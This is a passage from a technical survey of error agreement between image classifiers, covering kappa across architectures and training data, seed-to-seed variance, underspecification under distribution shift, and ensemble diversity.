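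Some models outside the main comparison help separate the factors. Four networks appear in two versions, one trained on ImageNet labels and one not. Without that training, CLIP and ALIGN assign each picture the class whose name matches it best, which is called zero-shot classification. Their other version adds a last layer trained on ImageNet labels and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. BiT was trained on JFT, a large collection of labelled images at Google, without captions. Its first version maps JFT classes to ImageNet classes, and its second was trained further on ImageNet.

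| Network | Accuracy and κ without ImageNet labels | Accuracy and κ with them |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S | 63.3%, 0.38 | 75.7%, 0.54 |
| CLIP-L | 76.6%, 0.40 | 85.0%, 0.48 |
| ALIGN | 75.5%, 0.37 | 84.7%, 0.47 |
| BiT | 65.6%, 0.34 | 82.9%, 0.51 |

BiT has the lowest κ in the middle column, although it had ordinary supervised training on labels. So a network doesn't need captions or a new objective to fail on different photographs. It may be enough that the network wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, because it then has to guess which of several visible objects the label names. Some of BiT's errors will also come from the mapping between its own classes and ImageNet's.

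For CLIP and ALIGN, training only the last layer raised κ by 0.08 to 0.16. The rise is more notable for CLIP-L and ALIGN because training also raised their accuracy, which lowered the greatest possible κ from nearly 1 to about 0.73. Part of the difference between these networks and the ResNet-50 must therefore come from how they turn what they have learned into ImageNet classes. Some of the difference remains after this training, since CLIP-S with its new last layer has nearly the same accuracy as the ResNet-50, but its κ of 0.54 is still below that of every architecture in the main comparison.

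### What a dissimilar partner adds

Combining two networks is more useful when they fail on different photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues rescaled each network's confidence to match its accuracy, then averaged the outputs of each pair. Pairing the ResNet-50 with a retrained copy raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Pairing it with ALIGN, which is slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50, raised accuracy by nearly seven points, to 83.4%.

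Dissimilar pairs have more photographs on which only one network is right, but averaging their predictions also gets a larger share of these split cases right. If averaging does not change the results on the other photographs, the published figures imply that the share is about 61% for the retrained pair and about 82% for the pair with ALIGN. Confidence explains the improvement. When only one of CLIP-S and the ResNet-50 is right, that network tends to be much more confident than the other. Two copies of the ResNet-50 show hardly any such difference.

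CLIP-S does better on human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 does better on nature. The same division appears between CLIP-S and SimCLR, which learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. CLIP and SimCLR have related objectives, which suggests that the division comes from the training pictures, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect. However, the two networks also differ in architecture.

Subject matter accounts for very little of the gain, however. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 more weight on nature classes and CLIP-S more weight on human-made ones, accuracy rose from 80.424% to 80.452%, a difference of fewer than 15 photographs. Most of the useful differences between the two models must therefore be among photographs of the same class.

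Weaker networks can also improve an ensemble if their training is different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with BiT, at 82.9% accuracy, and reached 86.7% by adding only models with accuracies of 77.4% or less. They chose each addition for the accuracy it produced, so accuracy on new photographs would probably be somewhat lower. The best first model to add usually had a different objective, different data or both. For example, the best addition to CLIP-L was a supervised ImageNet network, and the best addition to a supervised network was ALIGN.

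### A different objective on the same photographs

SimCLR is one of several self-supervised methods, which train a network without labels. In the common "contrastive" form, the network receives two altered versions of a photograph, such as different crops, and learns to represent them alike and other photographs differently. Such a network might make quite different errors from one trained to name classes.

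*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2020) compared eight contrastive networks with 24 supervised ones, all trained on ImageNet photographs. It measured κ on three kinds of altered image: outlines, silhouettes, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. κ was as high between contrastive and supervised networks as it was within either group. Most of the contrastive networks, like the supervised ones, also relied much more on texture than on shape.

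Networks that failed on the same pictures did not always give the same wrong answer. As noise in the pictures increased, each network began to give one answer for nearly every picture, but a supervised ResNet-50 answered "knife" and three contrastive networks answered "clock".

None of those test images is a natural photograph. The evidence on natural photographs comes from the SimCLR network in Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' study. Its κ of 0.65 with the ResNet-50 is typical of networks with different architectures. In both studies, the contrastive networks still needed a last layer trained on ImageNet labels to classify images. The studies therefore show that using labels to train the earlier layers has little effect on errors, but they cannot show what would happen without any ImageNet labels.

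SimCLR was more robust than the other networks to some kinds of noise and low contrast, but Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to its objective or to the unusually strong alterations to its training images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports in its supplement a test of supervised networks trained with the same alterations, and attributes most of SimCLR's advantage to the alterations. An apparent effect of the objective can therefore be an effect of the training images.

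### Different pictures for the same architecture

The same supplement tests the effect of training data more directly by comparing a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which redraws each photograph in the style of a painting so that texture no longer indicates the class. The labels, architecture and shapes of the objects stay the same. If networks agree because they use the same easy clues in ImageNet, removing one of those clues should reduce κ more than changing the architecture does.

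| Compared with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Same architecture, stylized training pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The prediction holds clearly on four of the five sets. On silhouettes, changing the training data makes almost no difference, which is plausible because silhouettes have no texture for the networks to process differently. That set contains only 160 images, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.71 could easily be due to chance.

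BagNet-9 classifies a picture from tiny patches, so it cannot use the overall shape of an object. On silhouettes, edges and cue-conflict images, whether this architectural restriction or the training data matters more depends on the set. Averaged over all five sets, BagNet-9 agrees with the ResNet-50 slightly less than the Stylized-ImageNet network does. Architecture has little effect on errors only if it lets a network learn the same clues.

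Differences in accuracy may also exaggerate the effect of the training data. A network trained on stylized pictures should do much better on them than one that has never seen any. If the accuracies were 90% and 40%, for instance, κ could not exceed 0.14 even if the weaker network failed on every image that the better one got wrong. The low κ of 0.09 on stylized images may therefore be weak evidence about whether the better network's failures recur in the other. The test also uses only altered pictures, on which a change in how a network uses texture is likely to matter more than on ordinary photographs.

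### Shared features and shared errors

One explanation for these results is that the more features networks have in common, the more failures they share. Features are the patterns networks learn to use to tell classes apart. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) tested this explanation in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* with 20 ResNet-18 networks, each trained on a random 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures.

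They first reduced each network's last internal layer to its 50 principal components, the directions in which its values vary most over the test pictures. They counted each component as a feature, and treated components from different networks as the same feature if they rose and fell together across the pictures. This produced 680 distinct features. A few occurred in many pictures, but most occurred in only a few. The more pictures a feature occurred in, the more networks had learned it.

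For every pair of networks, Jiang and colleagues then compared the number of shared features with the percentage of mistakes in common. Pairs with many shared features always had many mistakes in common. Pairs with few shared features varied widely in how much their mistakes overlapped, but even the lowest overlap was above 35%. A further test with 24 architectures gave similar results, except that pairs with only one to three shared features mostly had much less overlap. Jiang and colleagues conclude that sharing many features leads networks to make similar mistakes, but that networks with few shared features may still make similar ones.

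This asymmetry is what one would expect if some pictures are hard whatever features a network uses.

Jiang and colleagues also put the account into a simplified mathematical model with two classes. A share p_d of the pictures contain common features and the remaining share p_r contain rare ones. A network is right if it has learned at least one of a picture's features, and otherwise guesses. Suppose that a class has t features of a given kind, that each picture contains n of them and that a network has learned c. The chance that the network knows none of the picture's features is

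q = C(t − c, n) / C(t, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Accuracy is then p_d(1 − q_d/2) + p_r(1 − q_r/2), with q_d for common features and q_r for rare ones.

In Jiang and colleagues' main example, 70% of pictures have 5 of 20 common features and the rest have 10 of 180 rare ones. A network learns 7 common and 3 rare features per class. It knows no feature of 8% of the pictures with common features and 84% of those with rare ones. It guesses on these and is wrong half the time, so its error rates are 4% and 42%, and its accuracy is 84.5%. If two such networks guessed independently, the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of picture would give a κ of only 0.23. Jiang and colleagues instead assume that networks with any feature in common make the same guess 90% of the time, which raises κ to about 0.55. Most of the agreement in this example therefore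 comes from similar guessing on pictures that neither network recognises. Because the 90% is an assumption, the example shows only how shared features could produce the observed agreement.

The measured relationship is also limited as evidence about causes. A network computes its answer directly from its last internal layer, so two networks with similar values in that layer will tend to give similar answers almost by construction. Evidence from earlier layers would be more informative.

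The account does fit the effect of training data. If networks learn features in proportion to how often they occur, networks trained on two random samples of one collection will learn nearly the same features, and a network trained on a collection of other pictures will learn different ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found signs of this when they combined the internal features of two networks and kept the most dissimilar ones. To reach 76% accuracy on ImageNet, they needed 2,304 features from two copies of ResNet-50, but 1,392 when the architectures differed and only 512 when the second network had learned from other data. However, a standard score for the overall similarity of two networks' representations predicted their κ poorly, so which features count as shared evidently depends a great deal on the measure.

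### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o, which accept images and text and answer in words, are trained even less like the ResNet-50 than CLIP is. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared five of them with supervised and image-text networks on 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs, which annotators had relabelled with every ImageNet class they could see.

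The results differ sharply according to whether the new annotators accepted the original label. These are the accuracies, by the new labels, on photographs in which they found a single class:

| Model | Original label accepted (16,177 photographs) | Original label rejected (1,894) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, supervised | 96.4% | 26.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2, supervised | 95.1% | 27.2% |
| SigLIP 2, image-text | 92.6% | 33.9% |
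| GPT-4o, multimodal | 86.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, multimodal | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| InternVL3.5, multimodal | 71.1% | 39.0% |

The order is almost reversed in the second column. Supervised networks learned from ImageNet's labels and probably reproduce some of the labeling errors, which multimodal models should be less likely to do.

These accuracies also set a minimum for how many failures the models do not share. If photographs with several classes are included, GPT-4o must be right on at least 290 photographs that EVA-02 gets wrong, about 9% of EVA-02's failures. The true number could be far higher. It also depends on the new labels, which are doubtful for the photographs in the second column, since a second round of checking often changed them.

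Kisel and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy on each class. Supervised networks had very similar patterns of accuracy across classes. Image-text networks closely resembled one another and moderately resembled the supervised ones, while multimodal models resembled the conventional networks less. These differences are evidence that the models have different weaknesses, but two models that do poorly on the same classes can still misclassify different photographs within them.

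Some of the multimodal models' failures do not come from poor vision. LLaVA-OneVision processes images with a SigLIP network, yet it scores 70.6% on the new labels, while a SigLIP classifier scores 86.5%. The SigLIP classifier is therefore right where LLaVA-OneVision is wrong on at least 15.9% of the photographs. The extra errors may come from the language component or from the way the test converts free text into a class. LLaVA-OneVision gave an answer outside the permitted list for 27% of the photographs, and GPT-4o did so for 5%.

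A multimodal model's answer can also depend on the other pictures in the request. When Kisel and colleagues sent Qwen3-VL ten photographs at a time, its accuracy against the original labels was 63% when the classes were mixed and 77% when all ten photographs had the same original label, because it tended to repeat one answer for the whole group. For GPT-4o, the figures were 76% and 86%. The same model can therefore misclassify a photograph in one test and classify the same photograph correctly in another.

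## Networks that differ only in their random seed

Repeated runs of the same training recipe provide the baseline for judging every other difference between networks. A few runs are enough to measure average agreement, but estimating how often each image is misclassified takes far more. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs), changing only the seed.

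### Lucky seeds

After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation between runs was 0.15 percentage points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Some runs exceeded 95%, so they made over 10% fewer errors than the average run.

Jordan tested whether such runs are better by splitting the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also do well on the other. They did after 4 epochs of training, but after 64 epochs the correlation had almost disappeared. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

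The same independence appears between individual images. 36.2% of the runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. The actual share differed from the expected share by more than two percentage points in only five of nearly 50 million pairs of test images.

If errors on different images are independent, the error rates of the images determine how much accuracy varies between runs. An image that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, contributes nothing to the variation. An image with an even chance of an error contributes the most. With ε_i for the error rate of image i, the variance of accuracy on n images is

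(1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the 64-epoch networks, and Jordan observed 0.149. It predicts 0.22 for the 4-epoch networks, but Jordan observed 0.56.

The gap between prediction and observation reveals how much the runs really differ in quality. A better network tends to be right more often on all kinds of images, so its errors on different images are no longer independent, and the variance of its test accuracy rises above the prediction. Jordan proves that

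n/(n − 1) · [observed variance − (1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)]

is an unbiased estimate of the distribution-wise variance, which is the variance between runs in accuracy on the whole population of images that the test set samples. The estimate equals the average covariance between errors on two different images. It gives a standard deviation of 0.52 points after 4 epochs, but only 0.033 points after 64. By then, about 95% of the variance in test accuracy comes from the limited size of the test set.

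This result depends on well-chosen training settings. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance rose fivefold.

### Independent errors and a high κ

Independent errors are compatible with the κ of 0.6 to 0.7 that earlier experiments found between networks. Jordan tested whether runs that miss one image are more likely to miss another, whereas κ measures how much two runs fail on the same images. Two runs will usually both miss an image with a 90% error rate, even if missing it has no connection with missing any other image.

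Two runs with separate seeds are also independent of each other on any given image, so the formula for classifiers that share only the difficulty of images, κ = Var(ε)/(m(1 − m)), applies to them exactly. Here m is the average error. Combined with Jordan's formula, it gives the standard deviation of test accuracy that independent errors would produce:

√[m(1 − m)(1 − κ)/n]

A high κ therefore makes accuracy more stable. If every image were equally hard, κ would be 0 and the variance on CIFAR-10 would be about 2.5 times what Jordan observed.

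The formula also makes it possible to calculate κ from the published spread of accuracy. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet as well, which allows a comparison. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the others:

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94.4% | 71.0% |
| Standard deviation on the test images | 0.149 points | 0.118 points |
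| Estimated true standard deviation | 0.033 points | 0.034 points |
| κ between two runs | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Share of one run's failures that recur in another | 62% | 78% |
| Images that exactly one of two runs gets right | 4.2% | 12.8% |

These values of κ are very close to those from direct comparisons. Mania and colleagues' figures gave about 0.6 for different architectures on CIFAR-10, and Meding and colleagues found about 0.7 on ImageNet whether they changed the seed or the architecture. On CIFAR-10, networks with different architectures therefore share about as many failures as repeated runs of one network, although accuracies differed slightly between the two studies.

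Jordan traces the remaining variation between runs to a property called class-wise calibration. If 30% to 40% of runs call certain images "cat", about 30% to 40% of those images really are cats. The split between runs thus reflects how uncertain the class is, given what this kind of network can learn from its training data. (Researchers also use this property to estimate accuracy from disagreement, without labels.)

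In a task with two classes, calibration implies that the variance of test accuracy is about m/2n. Jordan checked this on 511 tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and the formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation between tasks in the spread of test accuracy. Calibration also implies that half of one run's failures in such a task recur in another run, however accurate the networks are.

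### A single changed bit

A seed controls several chance elements at once. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied them one at a time. For each row of the following table, they trained 100 copies of a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of about 90%:

| What varied between runs | Disagreement rate | Standard deviation of accuracy |
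|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 0.23 points |
| Order of the training images | 10.6% | 0.25 points |
| Random cropping and flipping of training images | 10.7% | 0.23 points |
| Small unpredictable differences in the graphics card's arithmetic | 10.5% | 0.22 points |
| All of these together | 10.7% | 0.26 points |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% | 0.21 points |

In the last row, the networks started out almost identical. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of one such pair were more than 10 points apart after three epochs, though they ended at 90.0% and 90.1%. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a one-bit change also led to about as much disagreement as varying everything, with pairs disagreeing on 20.6% and 20.7% of photographs respectively.

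Training thus amplifies any small difference until two networks differ about as much as networks from unrelated runs. This would explain why Meding and colleagues found the same κ for hardware randomness as for new starting weights. It also means that the effects of several small changes do not add up, since one change alone produces the full variation.

But the amplification takes time. Jordan repeated the experiment by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. In short training runs, they disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5%, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether starting weights or data order matters more, and differences in training length may be one reason.

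The variation in accuracy does not come mainly from the first few epochs. When Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let it vary, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when it varied from the start.

Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, gave exactly the same answers on every test image after a one-bit change. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to bring back the instability. The training images and the learning algorithm therefore determine almost completely which images a linear classifier misses, but only how likely a deeper network is to miss each image.

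Averaging the outputs of many networks removes most of this chance variation. When Summers and Dinneen compared the averages of two groups of 20 networks, the averages disagreed on 2.0% of images, compared with 10.7% for two single networks. The errors that remain after averaging mostly recur whenever networks are trained with the same recipe, but one cannot tell from repeated runs whether they come from the images, the labels, the training data or the algorithm.

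### Underspecification

All these test images came from the same source as the training images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that the seed matters more under distribution shift, when test images differ systematically from the training images. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score alike on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data.

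Suppose boats in the training photographs are always on water. A network can recognise them by their shape or by the water, and both methods work equally well on similar test photographs. How much a network relies on each may then depend on its random seed. Two runs with the same test accuracy could give different answers for a boat on a trailer.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which using the wrong clue improves accuracy on the training data. One published skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks carried information that was not always visible in the skin, so the most accurate network on such data had to use them. Repeated runs should then all fail on unmarked lesions, whereas underspecification should produce failures that differ from run to run.

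If runs with different seeds fail on different photographs, the training data cannot have fully determined the solution. Even when all the runs fail in the same way, the data may still be compatible with a better solution that the learning algorithm never finds with any seed.

### Accuracy on shifted images

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also took BiT, already trained on JFT, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it on ImageNet. On the ImageNet validation set, accuracy was 75.9% ± 0.11 for ResNet-50 and 86.2% ± 0.09 for BiT. They then tested both groups on ObjectNet and on the strongest alterations in ImageNet-C. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

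| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The random seed affects accuracy most on images altered by software. On pixelated images, the accuracy of ResNet-50 runs has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so some runs are several points better than others. Their accuracy on ordinary images does little to predict which runs those are. The spread is far smaller on ObjectNet, the only set of natural photographs among the shifted images.

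BiT's larger spread on ObjectNet may not come from the seed alone. Its 30 copies also differed in their starting weights for fine-tuning, which were either zeros or random numbers from one of two distributions. D'Amour and colleagues do not report the spread within each of these three groups.

Even a spread of 0.2 points could result from independent errors on a limited number of photographs. D'Amour and colleagues therefore compared the observed spread with the spread expected if errors were distributed at random between the runs. On ObjectNet, chance alone would rarely produce so large a spread (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and p < 0.001 for BiT). On ImageNet, the spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.203 and 0.474). Some runs are therefore really better than others on ObjectNet, but the p-values do not measure the size of the difference.

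Jordan supplies that estimate. The 1,000 ResNet-18 networks allow the noise of a finite test set to be subtracted:

| Test images | Estimated true standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

Runs differ about five times as much on ObjectNet as on the validation set, but the differences are still small. Even on ImageNet-Sketch, it would take about 50 runs to find two whose true accuracies differ by more than one percentage point.

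A seed that does well on one shifted set does not generally do better on others. Accuracy on ImageNet-R explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, probably because both contain many sketches. For every other pair of sets, the figure was below 1%. The seed therefore seems to affect particular abilities, such as recognising objects in drawings, rather than a network's general robustness.

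A theory that Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry proposed in 2024 for a simple linear model may explain this. If a feature never occurs in the training data, training does not change the weights attached to it, so they keep their random starting values. These weights make no difference on familiar images but affect the model's output when the feature appears. Jordan considers the results for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2 evidence that the theory also holds for neural networks. A stronger test would be to vary only the data order. If the theory holds, this should produce less spread on sketches than changing the starting weights does. The comparison of separate sources of randomness used only ordinary test images, so it did not test this prediction.

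### Disagreement on ObjectNet

The disagreement rates look much larger than the differences in accuracy between runs. D'Amour and colleagues report that two ResNet-50 runs disagree on 16.0% of ImageNet photographs but 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs. For BiT, the rates are 6.4% and 25.3%.

Part of this increase comes from which classes are compared, rather than from how the photographs were taken. The 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet are harder for the networks than the average ImageNet class. On ImageNet photographs of these classes, disagreement is already 24.5% for ResNet-50 and 9.4% for BiT. The fair comparison for ResNet-50 is therefore between 24.5% on ImageNet and 50.9% on ObjectNet.

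The disagreement rate also counts photographs that both networks get wrong in different ways. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that exactly one of two ResNet-50 runs was right on 8.5% of ImageNet photographs. If the same holds for D'Amour and colleagues' networks, nearly half of their 16.0% disagreement comes from photographs that both networks get wrong.

On ObjectNet, a ResNet-50 gets about 74% of photographs wrong, so two runs have many more chances to give different wrong answers. The small spread in accuracy between runs allows a rough estimate of how often they do, because accuracy would vary more if chance decided the outcome on a large share of photographs. The 113 classes contain about 18,000 photographs if they are of average size. Allowing for rounding, a standard deviation of 0.2 points then implies that exactly one of two runs is right on at most about 23% of the photographs.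 On at least 28%, the two runs must give different wrong answers.

By the same calculation, κ between two ResNet-50 runs on ObjectNet is at least about 0.4. Most of their disagreements are therefore on photographs that both runs misclassify, but with different wrong labels. A second run would correct far fewer errors than the disagreement rate of 50.9% suggests.

### Retinal and skin photographs

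D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in two medical systems. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. They then tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

AUC varied more between copies on photographs from the new camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. But the new camera set had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, and a smaller test set produces more spread by itself. If errors were independent and the images similarly difficult, the standard deviation of accuracy would be 3.6 times as large on the smaller set, and AUC should behave similarly. The significance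 test allowed for uncertainty in the two standard deviations, but not for the extra spread expected from a smaller test set.

Better evidence comes from the networks' calibration, or how well their predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. D'Amour and colleagues show two copies with nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A doctor relying on these probabilities could therefore get different advice from two copies that looked equally good in testing. The comparison covers only two of the ten copies, so it can't show how common this is.

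The other system classifies skin conditions from ordinary clinical photographs. D'Amour and colleagues again trained ten copies and measured how much accuracy varied between them for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark. To allow for the different group sizes, they shuffled the skin types among the photographs and recalculated the spread:

| Skin type | Photographs | p-value for the spread between copies |
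|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV varies more than chance would readily explain. With four tests, its p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence, and a standard correction would raise it to 0.12. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

### Claims that one method is better

Variation between seeds also affects comparisons between methods. If researchers train only one network with each method, one may score higher because of a lucky seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) simulates how often this might lead to false claims in medical imaging.

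They started from an existing statistical model that estimates the probability that the method with the higher score is not really better. It had given a probability above 5% for 86% of the classification papers examined, considering only the limited number of test images. Sanchez and colleagues added variation between seeds. For image segmentation, where a network outlines a structure such as a tumour, the squared standard error of the difference between two methods becomes

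(s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s_A and s_B describe how much each method's score varies from image to image, r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds. For classification, random variation of the same size was added to each accuracy.

Adding test images reduces only the first of the three terms. If δ is one percentage point for both methods, the difference between them has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, however large the test set is. In the simulations, a claim that one method was better was reliable only when the methods differed by more than 3 points. For classifiers tested on fewer than 300 images, even a difference of 6 points was not enough.

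These thresholds are probably too high, because the calculation seems to count some of the noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues took their estimate of one point from published repeated runs, and the classification studies among them had only 82 to 188 test cases. Jordan's results show that much of the spread on a small test set comes from its size, which the first term already covers. If errors were independent and varied as they do in Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy on 100 images would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points even with no real difference between seeds. The calculation should instead add the distribution-wise variance, which may be much smaller.

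Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates come from small datasets and may exaggerate the problem for large test sets. But when the true spread is large, they are still right that more test images cannot make up for training each method only once.

### How much the seed matters for natural shifts

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) question how far underspecification applies to computer vision. They compared many different models and found that accuracy on ordinary images closely predicts accuracy on several shifted test sets. They accept that results vary widely on some ImageNet-C alterations. They argue that accuracy on ObjectNet remains predictable, even if it varies somewhat more than on ImageNet. They also point out that D'Amour and colleagues did not correct the skin-type results for multiple tests.

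Miller and colleagues see no clear contradiction between the two studies, and the numbers support this view. Their comparison covers models whose accuracies differ by tens of points, so a spread of 0.2 or 0.5 points between seeds would hardly be visible. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so even a small spread stands out. Both studies can be right about ObjectNet, since accuracy varies between seeds, but much less than it varies between models.

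Accuracy is much less predictable on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The variation remained high after they averaged ten runs of each model, so the seed cannot be the only reason for it. Stronger alterations of the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it. Underspecification can therefore be serious, but these images are very different from ordinary photographs.

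*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tasks with realistic distribution shifts that includes Camelyon17, reports that, leaving out two text datasets, results vary between runs about as much on shifted data as on unshifted data. One possible reason is that the training data come from several sources. In the wildlife task, for example, networks are trained on photographs from over 200 camera traps and tested on photographs from traps in new places. A network that relies on the background at one trap would already do badly at the others during training. *WILDS* also provides separate shifted data for choosing between models.

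This is weak evidence about photographs, since the tasks also include molecules and computer code and use different scores. But it suggests that the extra variation under distribution shift depends on the training data and is not inevitable.

These studies disagree mainly about how much accuracy varies, but networks with nearly the same accuracy can still fail on many different images. Two of Jordan's ResNet-18 networks typically differ by only about 80 in their total number of failures on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Yet on about 6,400 of those photographs, one network is right and the other is wrong, with each right on roughly 3,200. Changing the seed therefore replaces more than a fifth of a network's failures on ordinary photographs.

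## What is gained by combining networks

Two networks trained the same way each correctly classify thousands of ImageNet photographs that the other gets wrong. These differences are useful only if some rule can pick the right answer without seeing the label. Measuring the accuracy of an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined, tests whether this is possible. The ensemble can choose the class that gets the most votes, or it can average the probabilities that the networks assign to each class, which gives confident networks more influence.

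### A vote on easy, hard and in-between photographs

Suppose every run classifies the same 70% of the photographs correctly and the same 10% incorrectly. On the other 20%, each run errs with probability 0.3, independently of the other runs. A single run then errs on 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 16.0% of all the photographs. A majority vote of three runs fails on one of the remaining 20% if at least two runs are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The vote's total error is therefore 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.216 = 14.3%.

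The last column below shows what would happen if networks with the same accuracy had an error rate of 0.16 on every photograph:

| Networks in the vote | Error in the example | Error if all photographs were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 3.2% |
| Very many | close to 10% | close to 0% |

Adding more runs cannot lower the error rate below 10%, because the networks share those failures. κ between two networks in the example is 0.69, the same as between two ResNet-18 runs on ImageNet, so the amount of sharing is realistic. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles often have five members in practice, and the gains diminish beyond that.

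A vote helps on the in-between photographs only because each network is right on them more than half the time. According to *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011), Hansen and Salamon proved in 1990 that voting can remove the error on an example if the networks err independently and less than half the time. If each network had a 0.6 probability of error on the in-between photographs and all the wrong networks gave the same answer, one network would err on 22% of all photographs, a vote of three on 23%, and a very large vote on 30%. The error that remains after a very large vote therefore includes photographs that most runs miss, as well as those that all runs miss. If the wrong answers are spread over several classes, however, the correct class can win with fewer than half the votes.

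### Average error minus diversity

For one kind of error, combining networks never does worse than the average member. Let M networks give the outputs q₁ to q_M for a picture, let q̄ be their average and let y be the correct value. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) with the identity

(q̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (q_i − y)² − (1/M) Σ (q_i − q̄)²

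The squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their outputs from the mean output. Suppose that two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, where the ideal value is 1. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, and their diversity is 0.09. The ensemble's output is 0.6, so its squared error is 0.16, which equals 0.25 − 0.09.

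The diversity term does not contain y, so one can measure it without labels. It is also never negative. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite this result to explain why all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and a plain average.

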